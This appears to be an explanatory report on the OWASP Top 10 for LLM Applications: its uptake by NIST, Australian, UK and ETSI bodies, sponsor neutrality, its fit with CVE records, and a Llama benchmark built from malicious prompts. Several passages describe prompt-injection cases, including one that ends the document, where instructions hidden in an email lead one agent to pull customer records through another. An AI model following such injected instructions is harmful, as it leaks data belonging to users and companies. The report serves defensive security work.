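Companies could help distinguish between these explanations by sharing records of the attacks they blocked as well as those that succeeded. If OWASP is right, there should be many serious attempts, and applications with weak defences should suffer far more successful attacks than similar applications with strong ones. If experts have overrated the risk, attackers should rarely attempt such attacks even where defences are weak. Companies that expect attacks probably buy more protection, so the comparison would need to account for that.

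Controlled tests would help answer part of the question. Testers could attack the same application with its defences on and off, and measure how often they caused real harm. They would need to repeat each attack many times because, as Dunn pointed out, a prompt that fails at first may work on the third or fifth try. The results would show how much the defences reduce harm, but not how many criminals are attempting attacks.

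To check for expert bias directly, OWASP could ask a random sample of people who run LLM applications to rank the risks, then compare their answers with those of its volunteers and of people who sell defences. Rechecking the labels would take the least work. Reviewers who don't know the final ranking could reread a sample of the 6,639 classified incidents and mark every Top 10 entry that played a part in each, including the first cause. If prompt injection turned up in many incidents now filed under data leaks or excessive agency, the labelling would largely explain its low count.

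## How industry and standards bodies took up the list

In August 2023, Sotiropoulos used Infosecurity Magazine to seek comments from official bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US, ENISA, which handles cybersecurity for the EU, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Wilson hoped that regulators and standards bodies would build on the list. In July 2023, while the list was still a preview, the US Department of Health and Human Services had cited version 0.5 in an advisory on AI and cybersecurity in the health sector. The magazine reported that US intelligence services mentioned the list in a research project the day after its official launch.

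Those were only mentions. Few official documents link their own advice to the list or include instructions for developers to act on it.

### Official documents that cite the list

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI-specific practices to NIST's general framework for secure software. According to an online summary titled *NIST SP 800-218A*, the document's "informative references" include version 1.1 of the Top 10. These references are further reading, and developers can follow NIST's practices without using them. According to the same summary, the document doesn't cover deploying or operating AI systems, which is when many of the Top 10's risks cause harm.

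Australia went further in June 2024, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2024), the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, added a control to its Information Security Manual recommending that developers of LLM applications mitigate the Top 10. The control, ISM-1923, applied to systems at every level from non-classified to top secret, according to the agency's *Software development fundamentals*. In December 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) withdrew it and added a new AI-specific control under the same heading.

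The old control didn't name an edition of the list, so the ten risks that developers had to mitigate changed when OWASP published the 2025 edition, even though the agency hadn't revised the control. An assessor would also have had trouble deciding when a developer had mitigated prompt injection, since OWASP says no foolproof prevention exists. Either problem could have led the agency to prefer its own control, though this is a guess.

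### Sotiropoulos's standards work and the UK guide

According to his conference biography on OWASP's event site, he led the project's alignment with NIST, the NCSC, MITRE (a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He also represented OWASP at the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. His employer, Kainos, also said he worked closely with NIST, the NCSC and the consortium. Neither account names a document that resulted from his work with the American organisations, but his work for the UK government is much better documented.

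In summer 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, and many respondents wanted guidance on how to follow it. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) records that the department commissioned Sotiropoulos to write that guidance and that DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each version. The NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, also credit him with leading the guide and list the UK's data protection regulator among the reviewers. The NCSC was reviewing this guide within a year and a half of his asking for its feedback on a different document.

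The code has 13 principles, each with several provisions. For each provision, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the threat and suggests measures for four scenarios: a chatbot that uses another company's model, a fraud detection system, a company selling access to its own LLM, and a small organisation developing an open-access LLM.

The Top 10 appears mostly as training material. Sotiropoulos recommends that staff who work on the chatbot learn about it alongside guidance from the NCSC and the data protection regulator. He also recommends that developers and risk owners use its threats and mitigations in threat modelling, which means working out how a system could be attacked while it is still being designed. He suggests that a small organisation could hold a knowledge-sharing session when a new edition comes out. For the fraud detector,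 he recommends ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide that covers AI more broadly. He refers readers to those two and a NIST taxonomy, but not the Top 10, for a complete classification of threats.

The Top 10 is one of 16 documents in the guide's main reference list. The guide doesn't require anyone to use the Top 10, and it lets organisations meet the code in other ways.

OWASP (2025) made a stronger claim, presenting its guidelines as a "supporting foundation" for the UK's. Scott Clinton called their inclusion "a fantastic validation" of the project's approach. The inclusion is weak evidence of independent approval, because a co-lead of the Top 10 wrote the guide. Still, officials could have asked him to remove the references, and he recommended other resources where the Top 10 fitted poorly.

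### How much of the list reached the ETSI standard

DSIT planned to submit the code and the guide to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published its version of the code in April 2025, with 13 core principles that expand into 72 more detailed ones across five phases of an AI system's life (ETSI, 2025).

ETSI published the companion guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, in May 2025. It lists the Top 10 among many informative references, which ETSI describes as possibly useful but "not required for conformance". The guide has no normative references, ETSI's term for documents that a reader needs to apply the text.

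In December 2025 ETSI turned the requirements into a European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles, again only as an informative reference, but doesn't cite the Top 10. A reader would find the Top 10 only by following the standard's reference to the companion guide.

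A company that meets the ETSI standard will still address several of the risks in the Top 10. For example, the standard requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which is also OWASP's main remedy for excessive agency. Security engineers were using this principle, called least privilege, long before LLMs, so the overlap doesn't show that the Top 10 influenced the standard. Sotiropoulos's clearest contribution to the ETSI work is the guide.

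### Use by industry

Some organisations have used the list to organise their own advice. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, matches the entries to the alliance's guidance. Its suggestions for unbounded consumption include usage quotas, real-time alerts and manual approval of expensive actions. Sonar's *How the OWASP LLM Top 10 Applies to Code Generation* advertises a guide to the risks that overlap with code quality, which is Sonar's business. Both apply the list usefully, but they also direct readers to the publisher's own material.

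OWASP did its own, larger mapping in September 2026. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and ISO. A company that already follows an ISO standard could look up which of the standard's controls help against prompt injection, then see what is missing. This could save a lot of work if its auditors ask about ISO and its developers use the Top 10.

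The crosswalk is poor evidence of adoption, though, because OWASP did the mapping and the bodies behind the 25 frameworks did not have to agree to it. The 51 vulnerabilities also go well beyond the Top 10 to include AI agent and data security risks.

### Sponsors and the claim to neutrality

The project announced its first 11 sponsors in November 2024, in a press release that called the project "industry-neutral". All 11 sell security products or services, and they range from AI security start-ups to large companies such as Palo Alto Networks. OWASP told potential sponsors that supporting the project would improve a company's reputation as a "thought leader" and give it insights into industry trends.

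Some sponsors also help with the content. Lasso Security said it was proud to "sponsor and contribute to" the Top 10, and PromptArmor said it contributed its threat intelligence. Another sponsor, the data security company Securiti, thought the 2025 edition debunked the idea that securing generative AI was only about protecting the model or analysing prompts. Securiti wanted companies to protect data throughout the application, which suits its business but is also roughly what OWASP recommends.

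The claim to neutrality is fairly convincing as regards competition between vendors, because several sponsors are rivals and would probably object if an entry favoured someone else's product. But they all benefit when customers worry about LLM security, and their rivalry does not correct a shared tendency to exaggerate the danger.

The list's advice is the best evidence that it isn't a sales document. A developer can remove an unnecessary permission, keep passwords out of a system prompt or ask users to confirm a deletion without buying anything from a sponsor. Commercial bias could more easily affect the ranking, which still rests mostly on votes. OWASP could let readers check for that bias by publishing separate results for voters whose employers sell AI security and for all other voters.

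### Do LLM flaws fit the CVE system?

Sotiropoulos also suggested making the list more useful to developers by connecting it to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. CVE gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning or fix refers to. In his August 2023 interview with Infosecurity Magazine, he argued that CVE would have to evolve, because many LLM vulnerabilities involve unstructured natural language instead of a programming language. Wilson agreed in part. He thought that CVE could still identify traditional weaknesses in LLM applications, but that attackers might now combine English with database code in a single exploit.

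A CVE record usually identifies a product and the affected versions, and users hope for a new version that fixes the flaw. Prompt injection is hard to handle this way because a sentence that makes a model ignore its instructions may work on many products, fail on the second attempt and have no complete fix.

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms. These advisories warn about flaws in open-source packages. They often include a CVE number, and they classify the flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a related catalogue of weakness types.

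A search for terms such as "GPT" also finds irrelevant packages, so the researchers checked all 133 affected packages by hand. They judged that 84 were built around LLMs, 16 often supported LLM systems and 33 were unrelated. They drew a random sample of 100 from the 260 advisories in the first two groups. Two people independently labelled each advisory with one or more entries from the 2025 edition. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

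| Entry in the 2025 edition | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had several labels. Supply chain probably came first partly because every advisory the researchers looked at concerned a package that other developers might build on. Many of the flaws were therefore supply chain problems for somebody.

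Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness specific to LLMs. Many of the mistakes let an attacker insert code or commands, and others involved loading untrusted data unsafely. However, the advisories had no standard field to show that an LLM was involved or how an attack passed through it. In one case, an attacker's prompt changed the values that a model sent to a tool, the application failed to check them, and they reached an interface that could execute commands. A CWE label such as "command injection" describes the last step, while the OWASP labels also cover the prompt, the unchecked output and the tool's excessive power.

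These results partly support Sotiropoulos. The existing records omit the natural-language part of an attack, but the old categories still described the faulty code well, as Wilson had expected. It might be enough to keep an advisory's CWE label and add a field for the model's role, perhaps using the OWASP entries.

The study can't show whether CVE needs a more radical change. People who file advisories choose from a catalogue written mostly for ordinary software, so their labels will tend to look familiar. A weakness that exists only in how a model responds to language may never lead to an advisory. The sample had no cases of misinformation or system prompt leakage, an absence the researchers thought might reflect reporting practices. Sotiropoulos's argument is strongest for flaws like these.

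The labels are also consistent with the suggestion that incident counts understate prompt injection because some cases are recorded under other entries. At least 12 of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved improper output handling or excessive agency.

### The list as a test scheme

Researchers have also used the ten entries to decide what to test. For *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote ten malicious prompts for each entry and gave all 100 to ten models from Meta's Llama family. Five were general models, and the other five were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers asked each model whether each prompt was safe, and counted a detection if its answer contained the word "unsafe".

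The small Llama-Guard-3-1B had the highest detection rate, 76%, followed by the general model Llama-3.2-1B at 73%. The larger Llama-Guard-3-8B detected only 33%, and two base models detected nothing. Results also varied a lot between entries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged all ten prompt injections but none of the ten attempts to extract a system prompt. Shahin and Alsmadi concluded that small, specialised models often do better at security tasks than larger general ones.

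The test is too limited to establish that. All 100 prompts were attacks, so a model that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%, and the results can't show whether the small models could tell attacks from harmless prompts. The base models may have scored zero only because they didn't answer in the expected form, since they had no training in following instructions and the researchers cut off every answer after ten tokens (short pieces of text). Each entry had only ten prompts, so a single answer changes its score by ten percentage points.

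Many of the entries don't describe properties of a model. Llama-3.2-1B flagged all ten supply chain prompts, but this is little evidence of whether a company that uses the model has checked its software packages. Likewise, excessive agency depends on the permissions a developer grants. The list is a good source of ideas for tests, but testing most entries requires attacking a complete application.

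### What the list leaves out

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), researchers from Japan's AI Safety Institute and Information-technology Promotion Agency, praised the Top 10 in *Securing AI Systems* for turning complex ideas into clear, practical guidance. But they pointed out that the list doesn't aim to classify attackers' tactics and techniques, so it gives limited information about what an attacker must be able to do.

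The 2025 edition of the OWASP list has one entry for data and model poisoning, while Kiribuchi and colleagues treat them as two of their 11 types of attack. Someone who poisons training data might only need to edit a public web page that a developer later collects. Tampering with a finished model usually requires access to its files or a way to distribute an altered copy. ATLAS is more useful for a security team working out which of these its likely attackers could manage, because it organises attacks by the attacker's goals and methods.

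They also noted that the list is mainly about LLMs, which may limit its use for other AI systems. For example, a criminal might adjust a payment's details until a fraud detector that uses no language model accepts it. Sotiropoulos avoided this problem in the UK guide by using other resources for the fraud detection scenario. The limitation would matter more to a company that used the Top 10 as a checklist for all its AI.

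Most AI agents are LLM applications, and the list covers some of their risks, mainly under excessive agency, but OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with Sotiropoulos as a co-lead. He later told *Infosecurity Europe* (Poireault, 2026) that agents can act at machine speed, so defenders need to monitor and control them while they run instead of relying mainly on checks during development.

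He was also concerned about groups of agents. A paper he co-wrote argues that agents working together can discover new tools and combine them in ways the system's designers didn't anticipate. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send messages, while another can send email but can't open the records. Each has only the permissions it needs. But if the first agent answers questions from the second, an attacker who hides instructions in an incoming email may be able to use the second agent to extract the records. A developer who checked each agent separately for excessive agency could miss this problem.
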